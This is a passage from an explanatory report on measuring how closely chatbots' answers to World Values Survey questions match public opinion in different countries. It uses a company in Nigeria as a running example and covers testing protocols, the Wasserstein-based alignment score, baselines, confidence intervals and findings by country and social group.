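Daryani and colleagues discarded refusals and asked again, which hides how often a model refuses. This is reasonable when the aim is to collect a model's estimate of a country's opinion, but it could be very misleading when the aim is to measure the model's default answers. If a chatbot declined nine times to judge homosexuality and answered 9 on the tenth attempt, a study using this method would record a 9, although most users would have received no verdict.

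Rewording a question to avoid refusals has a similar drawback. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused to answer the survey's question about God's importance. The new wording made the answers noisier across the panel, and they went back to the original.

The better approach is to treat refusal as one more possible reply and report how often it occurs. Explicit refusals, balanced answers and unreadable output should be counted separately. A Nigerian user may not mind a balanced answer about abortion but may be annoyed by a refusal, and unreadable output is just a technical fault.

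### Survey answers and real conversations

There is only weak evidence that a model's survey answers predict what it says in ordinary conversations, where people might ask whether to leave a husband or how to tell their parents, but rarely ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10. Didenko and colleagues cite two studies in which models' stated values correlated at roughly 0.3 or less with their choices in concrete situations. In another study, which compared questionnaire answers with free-text responses to situations, the typical correlation was 0.04.

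Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined 700,000 real conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement. Claude itself labelled the values in each reply, and human reviewers approved 98.8% of the labels they checked.

"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 different values in Claude's conversations with users. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted or valued in only 3.0% of conversations. The values it expressed most often were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), none of which is a major subject of the World Values Survey. Other values depended on the task. When people asked for relationship advice, for example, Claude was unusually likely to stress "healthy boundaries". A survey question about whether divorce is justifiable would not reveal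 that habit, but the habit could matter a good deal to someone who expects to consult their parents about a marriage.

Huang and colleagues did not break the results down by country or compare them with public opinion, so their study can't show whether Claude gives Nigerians advice that most Nigerians would accept. It does suggest that surveys cover only a small part of what a chatbot expresses.

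The Media and Journalism Research Center tested consumer apps instead. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of eight chatbots about 30 national topics, in English and local languages. The study covered 15 countries, two of them lower-income (Egypt and India). Local or subject specialists prepared a short description of each topic, and a second group of experts scored the replies from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

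The replies were mostly restrained. Average neutrality scores ranged from 3.75 in Argentina and Indonesia to 4.69 in the United Kingdom. Egypt scored 4.38 for factual accuracy, partly because several chatbots described in detail how the authorities treat LGBTQ+ people. India scored only 3.50 for balance. However, experts scored these descriptions, and the researchers did not ask the Egyptian public. Most Egyptians could find a reply far too sympathetic even if experts gave it full marks for neutrality.

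Testing an app also differs from testing the model behind it. Most academic studies send questions through a programming interface, often with no system prompt. An app adds the developer's instructions and may add filters or web search, and the developer can change any of these without notice. The difference can be large, as in Kerche and colleagues' audit, where ChatGPT's normal interface declined to name a best country. A company that builds its own assistant should test the model with that assistant's system prompt, and a company whose staff use the ChatGPT app should test the app.

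### A protocol for the company in Nigeria

The plan below is for default answers. There is no agreed standard, and the numbers are a compromise between the evidence above and the cost of testing.

| Choice | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30, fixed in advance | Prevents anyone from picking questions to suit the result |
| Wordings | 5: the survey's own and 4 rewordings | The original allows a fair comparison with people; the others show how much wording matters |
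| Option orders | 2: original and reversed | Balances out a preference for the first or last option |
| Calls | 10 for each version, or 100 per question in each language | Libovický needed about 100 for stable averages |
| Languages | 4: English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba | Covers English-language use and the survey's interview languages |
| System prompts | The product's own, plus one in a different tone for the English test | Shows whether a small change in instructions would alter the findings |
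| Open requests | 10 topics, 5 phrasings and 4 calls, or 200 replies per language | Few enough for people to read, and closer to real use |

The multiple-choice part takes 15,000 calls, with 3,000 in each language and another 3,000 for the second system prompt. Each call should start a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and should use the product's normal temperature and reasoning setting. The prompt should not mention Nigeria, but it should offer the survey's scale and let the model decline to answer, as survey respondents could. For the three Nigerian languages, the company should start from the official questionnaires and have native speakers check the rewordings.

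The open requests should sound like messages from customers, such as a woman asking whether to leave a husband who has taken a second wife. Two Nigerian readers should label each reply independently, without knowing which prompt produced it, and then discuss their disagreements.

To test simulated answers, the company should run a separate set of prompts that name Nigeria and ask for percentages. Ten calls per question would match Daryani and colleagues' procedure. The company should never average these results with the default answers.

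For each question, the report should give the result for the original wording, the lowest and highest results among the other versions, and the share of refusals. If the chatbot's average rating of homosexuality stays between 8 and 9.5 in every version, the company can be confident that the chatbot's answer is far from Nigerian opinion. If the average for divorce ranges from 3 to 8, the company has learned mainly that the answer depends on how a customer asks. The company should also record the model's version and the test dates, and repeat at least part of the test whenever the provider changes the model.

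## Calculating the gap and judging its size

After its tests, the company in Nigeria has two opinion distributions for each question, one from the survey and one from the chatbot. It still has to express the gap between them as a number and judge whether that number is large.

### The alignment score

Most studies use an alignment score that *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced to compare models with the American public. The score is based on the Wasserstein distance (WD), also known as the earth mover's distance, which measures how far a chatbot's answers to a question would have to shift to match the public's. Each shift is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move along the scale, and the WD is the smallest total that produces a match. On a four-option scale, moving 10% of the answers from "agree" to the next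 option, "strongly agree", adds 0.1. Moving them there from "strongly disagree", at the other end of the scale, adds 0.3.

The WD is greatest when everyone in a country picks the option at one end and the chatbot always picks the option at the other. If there are N options, every answer then has to move N − 1 steps. Dividing by N − 1 puts short and long scales on an equal footing, and subtracting the result from 1 makes a higher number mean a closer match:

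Alignment score = the average, over all questions, of 1 − WD / (N − 1)

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 1 minus the difference between the percentage of the public who say yes and the percentage of the chatbot's replies that say yes. If 45% of the public and 85% of the chatbot's replies say yes, the score is 0.6.

Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the calculation and compare them separately. When the last option is a hedge such as "neither", they treat it as the middle of the scale. Each step on the scale counts equally in the score, including the steps from 1 ("never justifiable") to 2 and from 5 to 6. That is debatable, since someone who stops saying "never" has arguably changed their mind more.

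### A worked example

Suppose 10% of the public chooses option 1 on a four-option question, 20% option 2, 30% option 3 and 40% option 4. A model chooses option 1 in 40% of its replies, option 2 in 30%, option 3 in 20% and option 4 in 10%.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) gives a shortcut for calculating the WD, which is to add up the percentages from the left to get running totals, then add up the gaps between the public's totals and the model's. The public's running totals are 10, 30 and 60, and the model's are 40, 70 and 90. Both reach 100 at the last option, so it adds nothing. The gaps are 30, 40 and 30, which add up to 100 percentage points, or a WD of 1. The score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.667.

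| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | WD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | | |
| Model with the reverse split | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.667 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| Model that always gives the most popular answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.667 |
| Model that always picks option 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.733 |
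| Model that always picks option 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.333 |

The model with the reverse split leans the opposite way from the public but gets the same score as the model that always gives the most common answer. Both score lower than a model that answers at random. The score therefore rewards spreading answers across the options, and a high score does not necessarily mean that a model's answers reflect the public's view. The lowest possible score for this public is 0.333, not zero.

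The answer format also affects comparisons between studies. The same model may score higher when it states percentages than when it must pick one option, even if its answers lean the same way.

The WD doesn't show whether a model's answers are higher or lower than the public's, so the company should report the average answers next to the score. In the example, the public's average is 3. The model with the reverse split averages one point lower, at 2, and the model that always gives the most popular answer averages one point higher, at 4.

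### Baselines that make a score readable

Even a seemingly good score, such as 0.86, means little on its own. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) argues that the distance between two distributions is not enough to tell whether they are similar, and that the choice of baseline can determine whether they are judged to be.

The simplest baseline is the even spread that random answers would produce. Its score never falls below 0.5, even if everyone in a country gives the same extreme answer, and it reaches 1 if the public is evenly divided. A model that answered at random would therefore appear to represent divided countries better than united ones.

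Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in real models. They put 25 questions from a US census survey, on subjects such as health insurance and income, to 43 models and averaged the results over different orders of the answer options. The models' answers were closer to an even spread across the options than to the American population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were closer to the census figures than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions. In opinion surveys, including the WVS and Pew's global surveys, the researchers found that models tended to score best with the publics whose answers were most evenly spread.

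Those models are old, and current ones can be much more consistent. GPT-5.5, for example, answered over half of Wightman and colleagues' questions the same way in all 20 calls. But the check takes almost no effort, and it shows how much of the difference between two countries would have appeared even if the answers were random.

A model that always picks the middle of the scale can also score fairly well. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked Bielik-11B, a small Polish model, how important God is in the life of an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. It answered 5 out of 10 about 90% of the time, whereas 37% of such men in the survey chose 10. Its alignment score was still 0.635.

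Wightman and colleagues calculated how well an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint would agree with different groups of Europeans. It agreed more with some groups than others because some groups avoid the ends of the scale. This effect could not explain their main findings, but it may have helped Mistral Large, which tends to give middling answers and averaged 0.708, compared with 0.581 for GPT-5.5.

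Another possible baseline is the average of all countries. Liu and colleagues calculated how close this average was to each country and compared the result with the model's score. The comparison is useful in cases like Chile, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895, one of its best results, but the world average was even closer to the country's public opinion. However, combining dozens of countries spreads the average widely across the possible answers, which gives it an advantage over any model whose answers favor one side.

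A comparison with a neighbouring country is easier to picture. In an invented example, if Kenyans scored 0.92 with Nigerians and the chatbot scored 0.80, readers would have a sense of how foreign the chatbot's answers are. Kenya would have to stand in for a neighbour because no country bordering Nigeria took part in wave 7. The method works better in some regions than in others. Liu and colleagues found that Egypt, Jordan and Libya are close to one another, while Bangladesh and Myanmar are far from most other countries. In a similar comparison within the United States, Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the gap between the models they tested and the American public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

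Finally, researchers can split a country's respondents into two random halves and compare them. The score between the halves is roughly the best that a model could be expected to reach. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports a WD of 0.05 between random halves of the human answers on a scale that measures belief in a just world. Across many ways of setting up the models, the average distance between model and human answers was 0.19, and the central 95% of results ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Some set-ups therefore matched the human answers about as closely as the two halves matched each other, while others were much further away. With about 600 Nigerians in each half, the halves should differ only by chance and score about 0.98 or higher.

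The useful part of the scale can be very narrow. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), an even spread of answers had a WD of about 0.2 from the human answers, and the best achievable result was about 0.1. One solution is to calculate how much of the distance between these two baselines a model has covered. For example, if an even spread has a similarity score of 0.80 with a country, two halves of its public score 0.98 with each other, and the chatbot scores 0.86 with the country, the chatbot has covered a third of the distance.

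### What other measures detect and miss

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | How far answers would have to move along the scale | Which side the model leans to |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | Options that the model picks too often or too rarely | How far apart those options are |
| Correlation across questions | Whether the model ranks the questions as the public does | A constant shift, such as two points more permissive on everything |
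| Cosine similarity after standardising | Whether the model has the same priorities as a person | How strict or permissive each is overall |
| Distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map | A broad tilt in values | Disagreement within the country, and errors that cancel out |
| Person-by-person agreement | Which groups within a country the model agrees with | Whether the model reproduces the range of opinion |

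The Jensen–Shannon distance treats answer options as unordered categories. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. In the worked example, it is 0.20 for the even spread, 0.39 for the reverse split and 0.63 for the model that always gives the most popular answer. It therefore distinguishes two models that the alignment score did not, but it gives the worst result to the model that matches the largest group's answer.

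A measure that ignores the order of the options can be misleading. Santurkar and colleagues describe a public in which everyone answers "a great deal". Under such a measure, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is no closer to that public than one that always answers "not at all". For options without an order, such as a list of national goals, the Jensen–Shannon distance is better. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both distances and their average.

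The choice of method makes fairly little difference to how countries rank. Liu and colleagues calculated country scores both ways, and the results correlated at 0.86 to 0.93, depending on the model. But the choice can change how good a model looks overall. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), the same model answers to a security survey looked close to the human answers by a Jensen–Shannon measure and less close by one based on chi-square.

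Correlation across questions measures how closely a model's ratings rise and fall with the public's, not how far apart they are. If a public's average ratings are 2 for bribery, 3 for abortion and 4 for divorce, and a model's are 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the model is three points more permissive on every question. Questions that are easy to rank can also produce a high correlation. For example, people in most countries probably find divorce easier to justify than stealing.

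In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity to compare 20 models with Chinese and American respondents on 19 WVS questions about what can be justified. They standardised each person's and each model's ratings to have an average of zero, then treated each set of ratings as an arrow in 19-dimensional space and measured the angle between arrows. With ratings standardised this way, the cosine similarity between a person and a model equals the correlation between their ratings.

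Haslett and colleagues standardised the responses because some people give higher numbers than others, whatever the question. That is a fair reason, but on these questions a high average can also mean that someone tolerates more. If the company wants to know whether a chatbot is more permissive than Nigerians, standardising removes much of the information it needs.

They also compared people with each other. On the WVS questions, the average Chinese ratings were closer to those of individual Chinese respondents than to those of individual Americans, as expected. On a second questionnaire, about moral foundations, they were slightly closer to those of individual Americans. Some populations may look similar to almost everyone by this measure, perhaps because their members answer more alike, so a model's result needs a human result for comparison.

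Distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map works best as a summary. A model that overstates both a public's acceptance of abortion and its national pride could still land in the right place because the two errors cancel out. The map also uses averages, so a public split evenly between 1 and 10 looks the same as one split evenly between 5 and 6, even though the alignment score between the two is only 0.556.

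Wightman and colleagues compared each model's most common answer with every respondent's answer and averaged the results. This makes it easy to see whether a model agrees more with graduates than with people who left school early, but it gives higher scores to models that choose middle answers. In the worked example, a model that always picked option 3 would score 0.733. A model that matched the public's distribution perfectly would score only 0.64 if each of its replies were compared with a randomly chosen person's answer, because two random members of the public often disagree.

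Reporting the alignment score and the average answers for each question would meet most of the Nigerian company's needs. The other measures are mainly useful for understanding studies that use them.

### How precise the score is

A confidence interval shows how much a score might have differed by chance. Researchers usually calculate one by *bootstrapping*. They draw respondents at random from the survey, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. They recalculate the score, repeat the procedure at least a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

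The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of people in the group. Czolgowski and Iyasele calculated intervals for 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education. They were about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. A national sample of 1,200 is therefore large enough for a fairly precise score, but the score for a small subgroup, such as older Nigerian women with little schooling, might be too imprecise to be of much use.

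Such intervals leave out the variation in the model's own replies, which can matter far more. When Wightman and colleagues resampled only the respondents, the interval for DeepSeek V4's score ran from 0.608 to 0.609. When they also resampled the model's 20 replies to each question, which sometimes changed its most common answer or the set of usable questions, the interval ran from 0.594 to 0.650, about 60 times as wide. Wightman and colleagues conclude that a model's exact score means little, but that the differences between groups of people are stable, since they hardly changed.

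The company should therefore trust comparisons more than single scores. If it scores two chatbots on the same questions and respondents, much of the error affects both in the same way, so an interval for the difference between their scores is more informative than two separate intervals.

Most intervals also treat the list of questions as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 30 questions estimates the average for similar questions with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. That margin could easily be larger than the gap between two chatbots.

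### When one national figure misleads

Suppose half the people in a country answer 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answer 10. A chatbot that gives each of these answers half the time has a perfect national score of 1, but it scores only 0.5 with either half. A chatbot that always answers 10 has a national score of 0.5, the average of complete agreement with one half and complete disagreement with the other.

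Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, use *cultural consensus theory*, a method from anthropology for estimating what a group collectively believes when there is no answer key. The method correlates every pair of people's answers, then finds the single pattern that explains the most agreement. People whose answers follow that pattern closely get a high "competence" score, although the score measures how typical they are. The consensus answer to each question is an average that gives more weight to more typical people. The share of variation that the main pattern explains shows how strong the consensus is.

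Pothugunta and Lalor used WVS answers from ten countries. The chance that two random people belong to different ethnic groups is at most 17% in Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands, and at least 49% in Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States. Ten models answered as someone from each country under six prompts, which produced 60 sets of simulated answers per country. The researchers then compared the models' consensus with the public's on 12 topics.

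On religious values, the models' consensus answer matched people's on every question in the ethnically diverse countries and on 80% of questions in the others. However, the models' answers differed too little from one another. The main pattern explained about 17 percentage points more of the variation among the models than among people.

On science and technology, the models again agreed with one another more than people did, but their shared answer matched the public's on fewer than half of the questions. On well-being, the models failed to agree where people did. The main pattern explained about 30 points less of the variation among models than among people in the less diverse countries, and 3 points less in the diverse ones. The well-being questions include how often a family has gone without food or a cash income in the past year. Most people in Germany or Japan presumably answer "never",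 so this result may have little to do with values.

That difference on well-being was the only one between the two groups of countries to remain statistically significant after correction for testing 12 topics. The groups did not differ significantly on any topic in how often the consensus answers matched. This is weak evidence that ethnic diversity makes a country harder to simulate, although with five countries in each group the study could easily have missed a real effect. None of the ten countries is lower-income. The variation among the simulated answers also came from mixing ten models and six prompts, so it doesn't show how varied one chatbot's replies would be.

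The method could still help the company decide whether to publish a single figure for Nigeria. If a second pattern in the survey answers is nearly as strong as the main one, there may be no single consensus to compare the chatbot with. Ethnicity is only one possible division, and religion may matter more for questions about family. The company has separate percentages for Muslims and Christians, so it can score the chatbot against each group and calculate an interval for the difference between the scores. One national figure is probably enough for homosexuality, on which Nigerians largely agree. For divorce, the company should show both scores if the interval excludes zero.

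## Which countries' publics the models resemble

The company in Nigeria can compare its results with several published studies, which used different surveys, models and measures but found much the same pattern. Chatbots' answers are closest to public opinion in North America and parts of Europe, and furthest from it in the Arab world and parts of Asia. They tend to match public opinion poorly in lower-income countries, but also in some richer ones, including China and Libya.

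### The first comparisons

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined 2,203 questions from Pew's global surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They put the questions to a model made by Anthropic, where they worked, and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

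A model's answers could differ widely even from those of the public it most resembled. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it in the survey. Americans were the closest of the three publics, but the model still differed from them by about 40 points. Some of that gap may come from post-training, which tends to make a model put most of its probability on one option.

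Also in 2023, a Harvard team that included the psychologist Mohammad Atari used the WVS in a study called "Which Humans?". According to MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, its main finding was that language models align most closely with Western societies. Haslett and colleagues summarise the result a little differently, saying that the answers of OpenAI's GPT models were more like those of people in countries culturally similar to the United States.

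Tao and colleagues placed three GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, telling each to answer as "an average human being", and measured the distance from each model to 107 countries and territories. GPT-4 was closest to Andorra and Finland (both 0.36 units away), followed by Germany (0.50) and the Netherlands (0.54). It was farthest from Jordan (4.24), Libya (4.15), Yemen (4.03), and Ghana and Tunisia (both 3.91).

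The newer models in that study were no closer to the world's publics than the oldest one. The average distance to a country was 2.39 for GPT-3, 2.84 for GPT-3.5 and 2.53 for GPT-4. All three models had similar scores on the self-expression side of the map. They differed more in how secular they were. GPT-3.5 was much more secular than GPT-3, and GPT-4 fell between them. The published version, *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), added GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All five models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

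### Models from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed country scores, comparing eight models with all 66 countries and territories in wave 7. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had the highest average alignment score, 0.862. The models' scores were generally high for the United States, Canada, Chile, Thailand, Slovakia and Mongolia, and low for Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt.

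DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 0.897 with the United States, 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. On a ten-point scale, its answers would have to move by an average of about 0.9 steps to match Americans' answers and 1.9 steps to match Egyptians'. Its scores also varied more from question to question in the countries where it did badly, so it can match the public fairly well on some questions even where its national average is low.

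The prompt asked for percentages based on "how humans may respond", so these were not pure default answers. The scores seem stable. When Liu and colleagues reordered the answer options, each model's new country scores correlated with its old ones at 0.966 or higher. Khan and colleagues found that the effect of option order can be much larger than the differences between countries, but this is less of a concern here, perhaps because a stated percentage is less sensitive to order than a single choice.

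In 2026, The Economist put questions from the WVS to 25 frontier models and placed the models on the same kind of map. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length, reports that most of the models fell in the same quarter of the map as Western democracies, but they were generally more secular than those countries and put more weight on self-expression. xAI's Grok was an exception. Its answers were high on self-expression but much more traditional on religion than the other models' answers.

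If the models are more liberal than most Western publics, they may not match the American public best. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) reports on a test by Transformer Lab, a Toronto AI company, in which leading models tended to reflect Canadian opinion more closely than American opinion on a range of social and political questions. No country comparisons seem to have been published yet for models released since the summer of 2026.

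### Does a country's income explain its score?

Income alone does not explain how closely DeepSeek-R1 matches a country's public opinion. Of the six publics furthest from the model, three are in lower-income countries (Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar). The others are in China, Libya and Jordan, which counted as lower-income until July 2026. Mongolia is much poorer than China, but its public was far closer to the model.

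A model can score high with a country without leaning towards it or having learned much about it. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to score higher with countries whose opinions are close to the average of all countries. Mongolia seems to benefit from this, since the world average, as with Chile, was even closer to its public's opinion than DeepSeek-R1 was. Chinese opinion differs from that of most countries, so a model with fairly typical answers would score low there whatever its leanings.

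Comparing a model with the world average in each country is therefore more informative. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the average in the United States, and better in Canada and some other developed countries. It did worse in most of the world, especially in Myanmar, Egypt and Libya, so unusual opinions alone do not explain those three countries' low scores. This is better evidence of a lean towards rich countries than the raw scores are, although Libya is not a lower-income country.

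Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tried to separate the five parts of WEIRD. They asked GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 WVS questions on social values and measured the distance between its answers and those of 64 publics. They also gave each country a separate figure for each letter:

- whether it is Western
- how many years of schooling people have on average
- how competitive its industry is
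- its income per head
- its political rights

Each of the five factors, taken alone, was associated with a closer match in the model's default answers. Because the factors tend to occur together, Qi and colleagues put them all into one regression to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. Only two effects were statistically significant. Income was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of −0.47, meaning that richer countries had smaller distances. Being Western came next at −0.32, but only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.047). Education, industry and political rights had no detectable additional effect.

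This is the most direct evidence that income matters, but it covers a single model, now several years old. The regression also combined default answers with simulated ones. Naming the country in the prompt weakened the link with income but did not remove it, so the link may be stronger for default answers alone.

A bigger problem is that the regression had no measure of religion. People in richer countries tend to be less religious, so the income pattern may reflect differences in religiosity. The exceptions to the pattern fit this explanation quite well. Jordan and Libya are socially conservative but are not currently classed as lower-income. Romania, a high-income country where most people reject homosexuality, was 3.34 units from GPT-4 on the map that Tao and colleagues used, well above the average of 2.53. South Korea, which is also rich and fairly conservative, was 2.23 units away.

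Part of this follows from the map's choice of questions, though. They cover subjects like religion, authority and tolerance, so a model in the liberal corner will be far from conservative publics whatever their income. Settling the matter would require a regression that includes both income and religiosity, as well as questions on other subjects. Bolivia and other lower-income countries with fairly tolerant publics would be the most useful cases. If models match Bolivians about as well as they match equally tolerant people in richer countries, income itself probably matters little.

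Language does not explain the pattern neatly either. Models match public opinion well in English-speaking countries and several Spanish-speaking ones, as Liu and colleagues point out, and less well in China, India and Indonesia. But they also match it well in Thailand and Mongolia, whose languages make up little of the text on the internet. No study seems to have used a regression to test language alongside income.

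The evidence on internet use is mixed. Qi and colleagues found that the number of internet users in a country was unrelated to how well GPT-3.5 matched its public. The share of people online did not explain the advantage of rich countries, but internet freedom, a rating of how far governments and companies restrict access and content, explained part of it.

Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, reached a different conclusion about whether the share of people online matters. They put 42 WVS questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, and collected 100 replies to each. The models matched internet users better than other people, and did better in countries where more people are online. However, the paper describes the models as the latest versions available in May 2024, over a year before GPT-5 came out. Part of that description must be wrong, so the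 result deserves less weight than the others.

### Chinese models and Chinese opinion

Chinese models did not match Chinese opinion best in the scores that Liu and colleagues calculated for English prompts. This suggests that models do not simply reflect the country that built them.

| Model | Developer's country | Score with Germany | Score with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.883 | 0.835 |
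| GPT-4 | United States | 0.847 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 0.799 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3 | United States | 0.844 | 0.824 |
| Aya 23 | Canada | 0.818 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5 | China | 0.854 | 0.827 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.828 | 0.795 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.854 | 0.817 |

All eight models were closer to German opinion than to Chinese opinion, and the model closest to Chinese opinion was American.

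Haslett and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, using ten Chinese and ten American models. They compared the models with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents on the 19 WVS questions, and with 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The latter asks people to rate how well 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity describe them.

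Each model answered both questionnaires 20 times in each of six conditions. The prompt was in English or Chinese, and it told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or mentioned no nationality.

The models resembled Americans more than Chinese people on both questionnaires, regardless of where the models came from. On the World Values Survey questions, cosine similarity was 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and the model's country of origin made no detectable difference.

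Changing the prompt had little effect on how similar the models' answers were to respondents'. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity was 0.042 higher when the prompt was in the respondent's language, 0.038 higher when the prompt gave the model the respondent's nationality, and 0.008 higher when the model came from the respondent's country. All three effects were smaller on the moral questionnaire.

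The researchers also removed one question or topic at a time to see where the gap came from. On the moral questionnaire, removing the statements about care reduced the gap by about a third. Americans and the models gave these statements their highest ratings, while Chinese people rated them about average.

On the WVS, no single question mattered as much. Removing the question on homosexuality reduced the gap the most, but only by about a tenth. Questions on casual sex, corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits also contributed. Chinese people were less accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Americans were, and more accepting of corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits. The Chinese models, however, rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

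The WVS result for default answers covers only 15 of the 20 models. It excludes Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 and DeepSeek-V2 because each refused at least one question all 20 times. It also compares the models with only two publics. Being closer to Americans than to Chinese people does not show that the models answer like Americans, and they may be closer still to Canadians or Swedes.

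Language may matter more than this suggests. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, put 260 World Values Survey questions to versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. The two findings are compatible, because a Chinese prompt could change a model's answers a lot without bringing them much closer to what Chinese people think. Both studies suggest that the developer's nationality is a poor predictor of a model's opinions.

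DeepSeek-V3.2 may be a partial exception. According to Why Evolution Is True, it was the only socially conservative model in The Economist's separate test of American political opinions. But a model can be conservative by American standards without agreeing with the Chinese public.

### Who within a country is closest

A national score doesn't show which people in a country a model agrees with. Wightman and colleagues studied this by comparing ten models' average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, with different groups of the 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, which makes this one of the most up-to-date studies.

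| Groups compared | Difference in average agreement |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People who feel most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

In each row, the models agreed more with the group named first. Agreement also rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's and doctoral degrees. It was higher for people in white-collar jobs, people interested in politics and people who were less religious. Agreement was low for Eastern Orthodox Christians and Muslims, and lower for Catholics than for Protestants. Age showed no common pattern, because the generation matched best varied by model.

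These differences are modest. The gap between Protestants and Muslims is about half a point on a ten-point question. A few topics may account for much of the gap. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gay rights and gender equality lowered religious people's scores, because most models either refused to answer them or supported equal rights.

Models agreed most with the people who spent the most time online and those who spent the least. They also agreed more with people on farms or in the countryside than with people in cities. The high agreement with rural people and those least online would be hard to explain if models just echoed the people who write most online.

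Sweden and Bulgaria are both high-income countries, though Swedes are much richer, and the gap in how closely the models matched their publics was larger than the gap between any two social groups. One possible reason is that Swedes are on average better educated, better off and less religious. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting respondents to give each country roughly the same mix of social characteristics. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Bulgarian and Swedish graduates still live with different politics and media, which seems to affect how well a model matches them.

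A respondent's country explained 28% of the variation in how much individuals agreed with Claude Opus 4.6, 7% for Mistral Large, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. Country and all 15 social characteristics together explained at most 43%. Most of the variation among Europeans therefore remains unexplained, so a company cannot infer much about a particular customer from nationality, schooling and religion.

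All of this evidence comes from European countries, none of them lower-income, so it does not show that chatbots also agree more with graduates in Lagos than with farmers in Kano. It is a particularly weak guide to religion, because Muslims are a minority in most of the countries surveyed and many of them are immigrants or the children of immigrants, whereas about half of Nigerians are Muslim.

The closest to a worldwide check on religion is a short analysis of DeepSeek-R1 by Liu and colleagues. The model matched Jewish respondents about as well as the world average did, and matched most other religious groups less well. The analysis pooled people from different countries, so it cannot separate the effect of being Muslim from that of living in Egypt or Pakistan. Wightman and colleagues call for similar work with Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, but no equivalent study of a lower-income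 country seems to exist yet. The Nigerian company's separate scores for Muslims and Christians would be a small step toward one.

### Do the models resemble any public at all?

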